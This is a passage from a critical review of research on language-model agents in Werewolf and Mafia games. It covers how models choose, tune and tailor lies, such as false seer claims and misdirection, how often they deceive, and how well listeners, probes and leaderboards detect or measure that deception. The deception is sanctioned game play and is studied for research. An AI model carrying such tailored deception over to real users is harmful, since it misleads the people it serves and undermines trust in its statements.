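The payoff is −1 at α = 1/4 and rises to 1 at α = 1/2. The robber should therefore make the others think "swapped" and "did not swap" are equally likely, whether or not it swapped. A claim that does this for one pair of listeners might leave a more trusting pair with the wrong belief, so the best statement depends on who hears it.

For the five-player game, Jin and colleagues divide speech into evidence, accusation and defence, each of which can be honest or deceptive. Speech is deceptive if it is inconsistent with what the speaker knows or believes. GPT-4 or Google's Gemini first writes down its beliefs about everyone's role. The policy takes an embedding of these beliefs and the discussion so far as input and picks a tactic, and the language model then writes a speech to match. If the tactic is "deceptive evidence", the language model still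 chooses which role to claim and whom to clear.

Games with language models are slow, so Jin and colleagues trained the policy on a fixed set of recorded games. GPT-4 played 40 role assignments three times each, which gave 120 games and 1,800 speaking turns. The training algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates how well each tactic will turn out and gives low estimates to tactics that rarely appear in the records, since there is little evidence that they work.

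These records contain one of the few direct counts of how often a model chooses to deceive. Players dealt a werewolf card picked a deceptive tactic in 75% of their turns, giving deceptive evidence in 39%, a deceptive accusation in 24% and a deceptive defence in 12%. Players dealt the seer deceived in under 2% of turns, and those dealt the robber in 23%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to robbers who found that they had become werewolves. The choice to deceive clearly depends on the speaker's role, but the figures do not show whether it also depends on the listeners.

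In the main test, one agent played among four others that wrote down their beliefs but used no tactics. Each figure in the table is a win rate over 30 games.

| How the agent chose its tactic | Against Gemini players | Against GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At random | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Language model chose | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Trained policy chose | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Naming a tactic did not help unless the agent chose it sensibly. Sensible choices may have beaten random ones simply by keeping villagers from lying, rather than by responding to the discussion. A random choice makes a villager lie about half the time, and a fixed rule to deceive as a werewolf and be honest otherwise would prevent this. Jin and colleagues would need to compare their policy with such a rule to tell whether responding to the discussion helped. The trained policy's lead over the language model's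 own choices is also within the range of chance for 30 games.

The examples that Jin and colleagues print include two false seer claims. In one, a robber who has become a werewolf claims to be the seer and clears Player 2. In the other, a player accused by the real seer, Player 3, claims to be the seer and accuses Player 3 in return. The second lie responds to an accusation, but so does the template rule in *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent*. Jin and colleagues also note that their agent claims to be the seer more often than any other role, which suggests that the model uses a familiar lie as its "deceptive evidence".

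### Tuning the speaker on judged behaviour

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to separating the decision from the speech. They argue that a code compresses what players can express, and that choosing among candidates limits an agent to what the language model proposes. They instead tune one language model to do everything, including deciding to lie, picking the lie's target and wording it. Their game has nine players, including three werewolves and, on the village side, a seer, a witch and a guard.

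The model first learns to imitate experienced human players, seventeen of whom recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasoning behind their actions, votes and speeches. The training material also explains players' slang and includes expert advice, such as how a werewolf can impersonate the seer. The model learns to write an outline before a speech, covering how it will label the other players and how it intends to vote.

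It then plays against a mixed group of opponents, including GPT-4o, Claude and Mix, an agent modelled on the Thinker design. Ye and colleagues label individual steps in these games as desirable or unacceptable, in three ways:

- Rules judge night actions and votes. For a werewolf, attacking a player with a special role is desirable and not attacking is unacceptable.
- Votes judge speeches, on the assumption that a player whom the others vote out probably spoke badly.
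- GPT-4o checks whether speeches contradict themselves or the events of the game.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses these labels to make desirable outputs more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. Unlike DPO, it does not need two responses to the same situation, so it suits a game in which each player speaks once and the conversation moves on.

Direct tuning lets a model lie without choosing a tactic from a list. The model reads Edith's own words, and training can affect whether it clears her, accuses Carla or uses a tactic that nobody has named. This makes its lies harder to study, because no policy gives the probability of each tactic. An experimenter has to sort the speeches afterwards or read the outlines, which are the closest equivalent to the Thinker's code. The lies may still be unoriginal, since the model begins by copying experts' tactics.

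The labels are also a crude way to teach agents to track their listeners. Suppose Farid clears Edith and wins her vote, but the other villagers vote him out. His speech is labeled unacceptable even though it persuaded its target. It might get the same label if the real seer had exposed him before he spoke.

Ye and colleagues describe a revealing failure of models trained only by imitation or self-play. One model played well when two players claimed to be the seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did. The number of claimants is on the public record, so this model struggled to adapt even to the most visible feature of the discussion. The mixed opponents were meant to prevent such rigidity. Tests with a 14-billion-parameter version show their effect on win rates:

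| Source of the labelled steps | Against GPT-4o | Against the imitation-only model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with mixed opponents | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Self-play | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| The recorded human games only | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Self-play produced the best results against the model used in training and much weaker ones against GPT-4o. One would expect this if the model learned lies that suit one kind of listener and kept using them on another. The drop also casts some doubt on the progress that Xu and colleagues measured against their own third-round agent. However, the comparison covers whole games, and Ye and colleagues do not report whether mixed opponents fixed the specific weakness with seer claims.

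Judging separate steps worked better than judging whole games. Step-by-step labels led to an average win rate of 55%, compared with 46% when every action by a winner was labeled desirable and every action by a loser unacceptable. The prompted agent of 2023 also scored its stored examples by which side won.

The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, won 61% of its games on average, compared with 55% for both Mix and the imitation-only model of the same size. Its 88% win rate against GPT-4o mini raises that average considerably; against Mix, it won 53%. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o play the village side, it made more mistakes against the fully tuned werewolves than against the imitation-only ones, such as abstaining more often and using the witch to poison more innocent players. The werewolves' behaviour as a whole, and perhaps their lies, had become more effective, but these mistakes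 do not show that the werewolves tailored either to the villagers.

Against teams of experienced human players, the model won 5 of 10 games as the village and 7 of 10 as werewolves. When people judged whether the other players were human or AI, they were right about this model 48.9% of the time and about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time. Imitation accounts for most of that difference, since people were right about the imitation-only model 53% of the time.

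Ye and colleagues also replaced the guard with a hunter, a role absent from the games used for tuning. They report strong generalisation. The tuned model beat the imitation-only one, but its average of 56.3% was almost the same as GPT-4o's 56.0%. GPT-4o also won 54% of the games between the two, whereas the tuned model had won 65% with the familiar roles.

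## Arenas and what their win rates measure

Most researchers who trained Werewolf agents tested them against opponents they had picked or built. An arena instead has models from several companies play the same game in the same harness and ranks them by their results. Its makers do not train the models and usually prescribe no tactics, so a werewolf's lies should reflect the model's own habits more than a designer's script. But the ranking uses only the results, and a werewolf can win for many reasons besides lying well.

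### Bidding for turns in Werewolf Arena

Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, describe an early arena from Google Research. Its games use the same eight-player line-up as Game Arena. Before each speech, every player bids for the turn by choosing a level:

- 0: it would rather listen
- 1: it has some general thoughts
- 2: it has something critical and specific to add
- 3: it urgently needs to speak next
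- 4: someone has addressed it directly and it must respond

The highest bidder speaks. If several players tie, the program picks one of them at random, favouring those the last speaker mentioned. A day's debate has at most eight turns.

In one game, the seer exposes a werewolf, and the accused player and its partner both bid 4, while everyone else bids 0 or 2. The werewolves are clearly reacting to the accusation, as almost any accused player would. Across all games, players who had just been mentioned bid the maximum about 40% of the time.

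Bailis and colleagues also asked the players after each speech how they would vote. The answers did not affect the game or enter the players' memories. In the debate they print, the seer accuses a werewolf named Derek, who invents a role for himself and accuses someone else. This turns an undecided villager against him, but the doctor continues to suspect the seer until another player supports the seer. The final result of a game would not show that these two listeners reacted differently to the same lie.

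On average, a majority settled on one player between the second and fifth speeches of a debate. A werewolf that waits until the eighth speech to tell its best lie may therefore be too late, even if the lie suits its audience.

### Gemini against GPT

The tournament had three Gemini models from Google and three GPT models from OpenAI, all since superseded. Within each family, every pair of models played ten games, five with each model as the werewolves. Each model also played five games against itself, and for every model except GPT-3.5, the village won two or three of the five (40% to 60%). Bailis and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules are balanced.

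The best model from each family, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played each other ten times. Gemini did better overall, especially as the villagers. GPT-4's werewolves spoke an average of 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's, and gave longer, more formal speeches. They tended to raise doubts indirectly, for instance by wondering aloud whether somebody had felt cornered by a player named Mason. Such remarks would fit almost any game, so they look like stock tactics. This approach often backfired because Gemini's villagers found the long, indirect speeches suspicious.

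Gemini's players wrote shorter, more emotional messages. One Gemini werewolf responded to a villager's repeated questions by asking whether he had found a "Werewolf Detector" on Amazon. The joke is aimed at a particular person, but mocking a persistent accuser is also a common way to avoid answering him.

In these games, one model played both werewolves and the other played the entire village. Bailis and colleagues observed that both models seemed to use the difference in their styles to identify the other team. A Gemini villager could therefore identify GPT-4's werewolves by style alone, without detecting any lies.

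### When villagers believe the seer

Bailis and colleagues also measured how often the village believed real seers who accused a werewolf. They counted an accusation as believed if the village then voted that werewolf out. GPT-4o's seers were believed 91% of the time, GPT-4's 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 55% and GPT-3.5's 20%. Bailis and colleagues suggest that good timing helped, because the two strongest GPT models tended to wait longer before revealing anything.

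The evidence for this is thin. The older Gemini Pro usually revealed itself in the opening round and was believed 75% of the time, more often than GPT-4, which waited longer. The samples are also tiny. GPT-4o's 91% fits ten believed accusations out of eleven, and Gemini Flash's 0% fits a single failed accusation.

A werewolf that poses as the seer relies on villagers trusting real seers. If GPT-4o's villagers believe seers much more readily than GPT-3.5's do, the same false claim could win against one village and lose against the other. Bailis and colleagues did not count false claims, so could not check this.

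They also simulated games without any discussion to show how much information matters. When everyone voted at random, the village won 1.2% of 100,000 games. They report that the village won every game when the seer announced every werewolf it found and the village always obeyed. The procedure they print cannot produce that result. Its werewolves choose victims at random, so about 15% of the time (1/6 × 7/8) they kill the seer on the first night, before it has checked anyone. The village then votes at random and almost always loses. A trusted seer must still help the village a great deal.

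### A separate score for each role

Xia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *WereWolf-Plus*, tried to look behind the win rate by scoring each role on its own job. A seer's score is the share of the werewolves that it checked, and a witch's is the share of its potions that it used well. A werewolf's score depends only on survival:

α × (rounds survived / rounds in the game) + (1 − α) × S,

where S is 1 if the werewolf survives to the end and 0 if it does not, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

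Suppose Farid poses as the seer and persuades the village to vote out Carla, the real seer. The others vote Farid out in the second round, but his partner Ben wins in the fourth. With α = 0.5, Farid scores 0.25 and Ben scores 1, even if Ben said nothing useful and Farid's lie decided the game.

The score for the sheriff, an elected player whose vote counts as 1.5, comes closer to measuring persuasion. After a first vote, the sheriff recommends a player to eliminate and everyone votes again. The score is the share of votes that change to the recommended player. Werewolf sheriffs without advice from earlier games scored between 0 and 0.053, so they changed almost no votes. But a sheriff who reads the villagers well might also score close to zero by recommending a player they already suspect, because few votes are left to change.

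In Xia and colleagues' tests, a model's scores vary greatly with its opponent. Doubao, ByteDance's model, identified other players' roles correctly 46% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 89% against GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.58 as a werewolf against Doubao and 0.76 against GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three models. Some of this variation may be luck, since each configuration was run for only ten games, but a score meant to describe one player clearly also depends on the others.

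### The Game Arena harness and its rules

Game Arena, whose eight-player rules are described in the first section, is much larger. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report 31,472 Werewolf games between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were available in February 2026. Models from different companies can play on the same side, so a player's style no longer reveals its team.

At each decision, the harness gives the model the rules, its role, a log of the events it is allowed to see, its own earlier reasoning and an instruction to put its team's victory above its own survival. The description of the prompt mentions no instruction to adopt a disguise, so a false claim in these games is better evidence of the model's own choice than one in the games of He and colleagues, whose prompt included such an instruction.

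The model returns its private reasoning and its public action in separate fields, and the harness shows the other players only the action. This should prevent many of the accidental confessions that Xu and colleagues saw when models returned reasoning and speech as one text, although a model could still write its secret in the wrong field. If the prompt grows too long, the harness keeps the most recent 75% and tries again, so early hints can drop out here too.

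The designers first had to find rules under which both sides could win. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight roles in 500 games under each set of rules. The table shows how often the village won, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| The doctor cannot protect itself | 72.4% |
| In addition, the speaking and voting order is fixed and a tied vote eliminates nobody | 60.6% |
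| In addition, the order rotates and the doctor cannot protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the village's advantage under the standard rules to a simple plan in which the seer reveals itself at once and the doctor protects it every night. The werewolves then cannot kill the seer, so it can report another check each morning. If the doctor cannot protect the same player twice in a row, the seer is exposed every other night and has more reason to stay hidden.

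That plan may well have been common, but the table gives it limited support. Only the last set of rules bans repeated protection, and the village's win rate falls by just 3.9 points when those rules are introduced, with a standard error of about 3. The fall of almost 12 points comes one step earlier, when the order becomes fixed and ties become harmless. Either change, or both, could be responsible.

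The same table shows why wins are an unreliable measure of lying. Gemini's werewolves won 26.6% of games under the standard rules and 43.3% under the final ones, although the model had not become any better at deception. The 17-point rise is almost twice the 9 points that the trained policy added to the werewolves' win rate in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

### How Game Arena turns wins into a rating

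Game Arena bases its rating on an imaginary game meant to identify the roles in which models perform differently. A plain average of a model's wins would mostly reflect its results as an ordinary villager, the role half the players have. It would also give easy roles, in which all models do about equally well, as much weight as difficult ones.

This imaginary game has three players. Player A picks a model, player B picks a model, and a third player picks a role. Let v(m, r) be the share of its games that model m won in role r. If A picks model a and B picks model b, the payoffs are

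u_A = v(a, r) − v(b, r),
u_B = −u_A,
u_role = |u_A|.

A and B each want the model with the higher win rate in the chosen role. The player that chooses the role earns the absolute difference between the two models' win rates, so it prefers roles in which these differ widely.

Always choosing the single most revealing role would make the rating depend heavily on luck in that role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore use a correlated equilibrium. In this setup, a referee draws a combination of role, model for A and model for B from known probabilities and tells each player only its own part. The probabilities form an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying. Many sets of probabilities usually qualify, so the rating uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible.

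Here is an invented example with two models and two roles:

| Model | Win rate as werewolf | Win rate as seer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 55% |
| Y | 40% | 60% |

Model X is 10 points better as a werewolf and Y is 5 points better as a seer. If A and B have different models, the role player would always rather pick the werewolf role and earn 10 points than pick the seer and earn 5. The referee can therefore assign the seer role only when both models are the same and every role earns nothing. The maximum-entropy solution is

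| Role | A's model | B's model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | X | X | 0.19 |
| Werewolf | X | Y | 0.11 |
| Werewolf | Y | X | 0.11 |
| Werewolf | Y | Y | 0.06 |
| Seer | X | X | 0.19 |
| Seer | Y | Y | 0.34 |

Suppose the referee tells A to use Y. The role is then the seer with weight 0.34 and the werewolf with weight 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17. Switching to X would gain A 10 points in the werewolf cases and lose 5 in the seer cases. The weighted gain, 0.17 × 10, equals the weighted loss, 0.34 × 5, so A has no reason to disobey.

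A model's rating is its average payoff when A always uses it and the referee draws B's model and the role. When B uses Y, model X gains 0.17 × 10 points as a werewolf and loses 0.34 × 5 as a seer, for a total of zero. When B uses X, model Y loses 0.30 × 10 points as a werewolf and gains 0.19 × 5 as a seer, for a total of about −2. The leaderboard would therefore show X at 0% and Y at −2%, and only a breakdown by role would show that Y is the better seer.

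The real calculation also allows for chance by treating each win rate as uncertain and replacing the comparison between two models with the probability that one is ahead of the other. The printed formula for the uncertainty, √(v(1 − v)), gives the standard deviation of a single game's result. Applied literally, it would turn X's 10-point lead as a werewolf into only about a 56% probability that X is ahead, however many games the models had played.

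v(a, r) is the model's win rate over all its recorded games in that role, not a head-to-head result, although the players are called A and B. The rating of a werewolf that is especially good at fooling weak villagers would therefore drop if the weak models left the pool, even if the werewolf played the same way.

### The ranking

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated the intervals in this table by repeatedly drawing games at random from their records and recalculating the ratings.

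| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

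Gemini 3 Pro's first place looks secure within this pool. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are too close to rank, and so are the two Grok models. As in the example, the best model has a rating of about zero.

In the ratings by role, the two Gemini models did well on both sides, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse as the seer, perhaps because they had trouble revealing their information without attracting suspicion. A weak overall rating may therefore have little to do with how well a model lies.

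A conventional Elo rating, as used in chess, gives the same order, with 151 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0 for GPT-5 mini. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means that Gemini 3 Pro's side won about 70% of the time when the two were on opposite sides. The 27-point gap between the two Gemini models corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for the higher-rated one.

Detecting a difference this small takes many games. If the roles were spread evenly, each model played a werewolf about 7,900 times, so its win rate in that role has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. With five games, as in Werewolf Arena, the standard error is about 22 points. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 games from their data, they found an average of two cycles per sample, in which, for example, one model beat another, which beat a third, which beat the first. The full data contained none.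 Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models on ten games per pair, or 210 games in total. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 came first, but with so few games, luck could have strongly affected the ranking.

Newer models have since changed the top of the leaderboard. In April 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.4 ranked first with 0.08%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with −0.38%, but gave no intervals. These ratings are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because adding a model changes both the equilibrium and the opponents each model faces.

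Google runs Game Arena, and its models led the first Werewolf leaderboard. The designers also used the eventual winner, Gemini 3 Pro, to balance the rules. Rules balanced for one model may suit its style of play, though nothing suggests that the designers favoured it deliberately. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google's announcement, credits the two leading models with noticing when a player's public claims did not match its votes, which would explain success as a villager. Kelly also says that the game can test a model's ability to deceive, but that ability is harder to infer from a leaderboard.

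### Why votes and survival separate models poorly

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated several finer measures than wins, such as how accurately a player votes and how long it survives, but these barely distinguished the models over the 31,472 games. Some of the measures came from the earlier benchmark that Xia and colleagues built on. Players identified others correctly about 65% of the time whichever model was playing, and every model's score for successful votes was close to the maximum. Important roles such as the seer and the werewolves survived about half the time.

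Votes are similar because the players usually agree on a target during the discussion. A player that votes differently draws attention and may give away what it knows. Suppose the seer has secretly learned that Ben is a werewolf, but everyone else is about to vote for Farid. A lone vote against Ben would help the werewolves guess who the seer is, so the seer may vote for Farid too. The seer's vote then reflects the group's opinion and leaves out what the seer knows about Ben.

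Werewolves have even more reason to vote against their beliefs, since they know who is innocent from the start. Suppose Ben and Farid are both werewolves, and the village is certain to eliminate Farid. Ben can vote against him to look trustworthy. That vote counts as accurate because Farid is a werewolf, even though it is a lie and Ben needed no deduction to identify him.

Survival has the opposite problem, because it penalises useful sacrifices. A seer may reveal a werewolf and die the next night, after nearly winning the game for the village. A werewolf may make a reckless false claim that gets both the seer and itself eliminated. The margin and speed of victory also varied little between models.

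### Two ways to reach the same win rate

A werewolf's wins also depend on its partner. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared the win rates of teams that differed by only one model. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro raised the team's win rate in every role. The effect of substituting Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role, the teammates and the model it replaced.

Over thousands of games, good and bad partners should average out, so Gemini 3 Pro probably does not owe its rank to lucky pairings. But a model can be a good partner without being a good liar, since it might back up the other werewolf's story, keep quiet at the right moment or choose better victims at night. In Xu and colleagues' training experiment, werewolves won more often as they got better at finding the seer, and killing the seer removes the player most likely to expose them. Teamwork matters at least as much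 in Blood on the Clocktower, a related game that *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) uses to compare models.

An invented example shows how these other skills can hide the difference between stock tactics and listener tracking. Suppose Edith has the deciding vote, and she trusts seer claims in half of all games and doubts them in the rest. The table gives the chance that the werewolves win.

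| How the werewolf plays | Edith trusts seer claims | Edith doubts seer claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims to be the seer | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Always poses as a villager | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Chooses the lie that suits Edith | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Always claims to be the seer, but kills more cleverly at night | 75% | 35% | 55% |

A werewolf that tracks Edith has a win rate 15 points higher than one that always tells the same lie. But a werewolf that always tells the same lie and makes better night kills wins just as often as the one that tracks Edith, so a leaderboard of win rates in the werewolf role would not distinguish them.

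Tracking also helps less against gullible opponents. If Edith trusted seer claims in 80% of games, always claiming to be the seer would win 52% of the time and choosing the right lie would win 58%. The advantage would fall from 15 percentage points to 6. A model could then rank highly against weak villagers by always telling the same lie, and a model that tailors its lies would have little chance to show that skill.

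Splitting the win rate by what the villagers believe would help a little, since the two werewolves that win 55% overall differ in the first two columns. The test would still be indirect, because night kills might also work better against some villages than others. A more direct test would measure how often each type of lie appears, P(L | h, d), regardless of who wins.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the full records of Game Arena's Werewolf games, including speeches, votes and, where available, the models' private reasoning. A researcher could collect the moments when a werewolf was about to speak, sort them by what a villager had just disclosed, and compare the lies that followed. The comparison would be confounded, because games in which a villager drops a hint probably differ in many other ways from games in which the villager stays silent.

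A researcher could avoid this problem by replaying the same moment with only the hint removed. Game Arena saves a complete snapshot of the game at every turn, and its code is public, so this should be possible with some extra work. The replay has to be run while the model is still available, and companies regularly retire old models.

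## Counting lies and measuring their effect on listeners

Win rates are based only on who won each game, although a werewolf may speak many times in a game. To see what individual lies contribute, researchers have examined games statement by statement, either counting deceptive statements or measuring how a statement changes listeners' beliefs. The camouflage counts of 2023 were an early attempt, but they did not separate werewolves' lies from the cover stories of seers and witches.

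### Labelling every statement

In *WOLF*, a benchmark released in December 2025, the players label the statements themselves. Its games use the same eight-player line-up as Game Arena. After each remark in the debate, and each explanation of a vote, the speaker privately records whether it was being deceptive, how confident it is in that answer, and which type of deception it used:

- Omission leaves out relevant information, as Carla does when she won't explain why Ana is safe.
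- Distortion exaggerates, plays down or reframes something true.
- Misdirection draws attention away from what matters, as Farid does when he answers Edith by asking about Carla.
- Fabrication is entirely false information, such as Farid's claim to be an ordinary villager.

Every other player then fills in the same form about the speaker, and adds a suspicion score between 0 (full trust) and 1 (certainty of deception). The program keeps a running score for each pair of players. If s is the listener's rating of the newest statement and D is the running score so far, the new running score is

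0.7s + 0.3D.

Suppose Edith's running suspicion of Farid is 0.3, and she rates his next remark 0.8. Her new score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If she rates the remark after that 0.2, the score drops to about 0.34. The score therefore mostly reflects the latest remark, although Edith can take the whole game into account when she rates that remark.

### Whether models can report their own lies

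The summary of *WOLF* reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns across 100 games and 7,320 statements, but the paper's breakdown by role looks very different.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

This table covers only 324 statements, about ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. Another breakdown, by type of deception, covers 710 statements, 40% of which the speakers called deceptive. These figures cannot all describe the same set of statements, so the 31% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often werewolves lie.

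Werewolves called their own statements deceptive only 4 percentage points more often than villagers did (standard error about 6 points). Ordinary villagers have no secret role or partner to protect, yet villagers called 71% of their remarks deceptive, so the label must cover much more than lying. According to the paper, villagers often admitted to hedging or to cautious omissions.

Werewolves' prompts tell them to hide their identities and mislead the others, so a werewolf that calls its remark deceptive in a self-report may only be repeating its instructions. A better check would be to compare each role claim in the game log with the speaker's true role, then see whether speakers labelled the false claims as fabrications and the true ones as honest. Asking for self-reports may also affect play, since a model that has to rate its honesty after every remark could become more guarded.

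### False statements and misleading ones

A false role claim is among the easiest lies to verify. An omission is much harder to verify because every statement leaves something out, and somebody has to decide what the speaker should have said. On the first morning, Carla holds something back to protect the village's best source of information and Farid does so to protect himself, but both remarks could get the same label.

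*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for detecting sabotage and deception, treats the speaker's side and the truth of the statement separately. Its Werewolf data come from games between seven models. They include 1,673 statements by werewolves and their helper, the minion, in which a judge found a falsehood, and another 1,673 in which it found none. All the categories are the same size, so these numbers do not measure how often a werewolf misleads without saying anything false. Still, a count of false statements would miss many remarks by players whose role is to deceive. To get false statements from the village side, the researchers replayed villagers' turns with an instruction to assert a specific falsehood, perhaps because villagers seldom do so unprompted.

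Another approach compares how werewolves and villagers talk, without deciding which statements are lies. In the 150 Chinese-language games that Cui and colleagues analysed, ordinary werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary villagers. The differences are tiny. For certainty, werewolves had 0.074 more dictionary matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words), or one extra match in about 1,350 tokens, which a listener could not notice in a single speech.

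Werewolves also appeared to use more emotional language, but the difference almost disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), from the dictionary. A werewolf who calls two matching seer reports "too much of a coincidence" is judging a claim and isn't necessarily agitated.

Human ratings gave clearer results. Three annotators who did not know the speakers' roles scored 392 speeches on scales from 0 to 3. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at disproportionate length and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. These habits may be signs of a werewolf, but they can also appear in truthful speeches.

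Even a correct label identifies only the kind of lie a player told, not why the player chose it for that listener. A false seer claim counts as one fabrication whether Farid uses it to clear Edith or to accuse Carla.

Totals can hide tracking completely. Suppose one werewolf fabricates in 60% of the turns that follow a villager voicing suspicion of it, and in none of its other turns. Another fabricates in 30% of its turns, whatever the villagers say. If villagers voice suspicion before half of the first werewolf's turns, both have an overall fabrication rate of 30%. Comparing P(L | h, d) with P(L | h, d′) would tell them apart.

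### How well the other players notice

*WOLF* scores listeners by whether their judgment of a statement matches the speaker's own label. According to the paper, when listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, and they judged 52% of all statements correctly. Figures calculated from the paper's printed counts are slightly higher, at 77% and 57%.

The listeners' precision of 77% is only slightly better than chance, because speakers had called 72% of the statements in these counts deceptive. Flagging statements at random would therefore give a precision of 72%. A listener who flagged every statement would judge 72% of them correctly, well above the actual listeners' accuracy. The actual listeners flagged 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those that speakers called honest, so they could tell the two apart only a little.

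The paper's discussion says that omissions often go unnoticed and that players catch fabrications more reliably. The results by type point the other way:

| Speaker's own label | Statements | Share of listeners who flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| None (honest) | 426 | 51.4% |
| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |

Listeners flagged honest statements more often than fabricated ones. With only 28 fabrications, this could be chance. It could also be that a specific, confident falsehood sounds more honest than a vague remark, which would help explain why a false seer claim can work. Either way, the figures do not show that subtle lies are safer.

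Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed between 44% and 46%. The paper presents this as evidence that players learn to recognise liars over a longer game. However, at the reported rise of 1.6 percentage points per round, a ten-point increase would take about six rounds. The average game had fewer than three votes, so the figures for the last rounds must come from a few unusually long games.

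A separate table of suspicion at the end of the game is also hard to reconcile with that trend. It puts villagers' suspicion of werewolves at 46%, of the doctor at 52% and of the seer at 54%. If those figures are right, villagers finished the game more suspicious of the doctor and the seer, their most useful allies, than of the werewolves. That fits the game results better than the trend does. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the village won 10, and the other 20 had no winner.

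### Models compared with people

None of these figures show whether models deceive well by human standards. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people that other researchers had recorded. In the model games, two of the ten players were mafiosi, the equivalent of werewolves, and the other eight had no special roles. Players could speak whenever they liked during a two-and-a-half-minute discussion.

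GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles removed, and named the two players it thought were mafiosi. It did this with the transcript up to the first day, then up to the second, and so on. Kao and colleagues treated less accurate guesses as evidence that the mafiosi were better at deception.

| Transcript up to | At least one found, model games | At least one found, human games |
|---|---|---|
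| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All | 52% | 59% |

The detector found both mafiosi in 8% of the model transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blend in better than people and so deceive better.

The evidence for this is weak. The overall gap is 6 points, with a standard error of at least 7 even if every transcript is treated as independent, and most games appear in the totals three or four times. The order reverses on the fourth day, though that day includes only 17 games.

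The transcripts also differ in length. At the reported averages, a model game contains about 29,500 words and a human game about 430, because people typed around six words at a time. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the detector, since it did better as the transcripts grew. But longer transcripts also include the names of more players killed at night, who cannot be mafiosi. Two random guesses among all ten players include at least one mafioso 38% of the time, and this rises to 52% once three night deaths leave seven candidates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from elimination, even if longer conversations were harder for the detector to interpret.

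The design also treats everything a mafioso says as a lie, so it measures how well a player blends in, which depends partly on how the innocent players talk. If all ten copies of GPT-4o make long, cautious speeches about voting patterns, a mafioso can hide among them without saying anything clever. A stock tactic might work best, because the other players are also making speeches that would suit any game.

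### Mini-Mafia: one deceiver, one witness, one judge

Some of these difficulties disappear in a smaller game. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed Mini-Mafia, which has a mafioso, a detective (the seer) and two villagers. The night always goes the same way, with the mafioso killing a villager and the detective investigating the mafioso. In the morning the detective knows everyone's role, the surviving villager knows only their own, and the mafioso has to avoid being voted out. The three players speak in two rounds, in random order and in at most 200 characters, then vote in secret. If the mafioso and the detective vote for each other, the villager's vote decides the game.

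Costa and Vicente propose that the mafioso's chance of winning, p, depends on three numbers:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = v × (m − d),

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is how sensitive the villager is to the difference. If the detective is ahead by 1 and v is 1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time. With a more sensitive villager, at v = 2, it wins 12% of the time. If v is 0, the villager might as well toss a coin.

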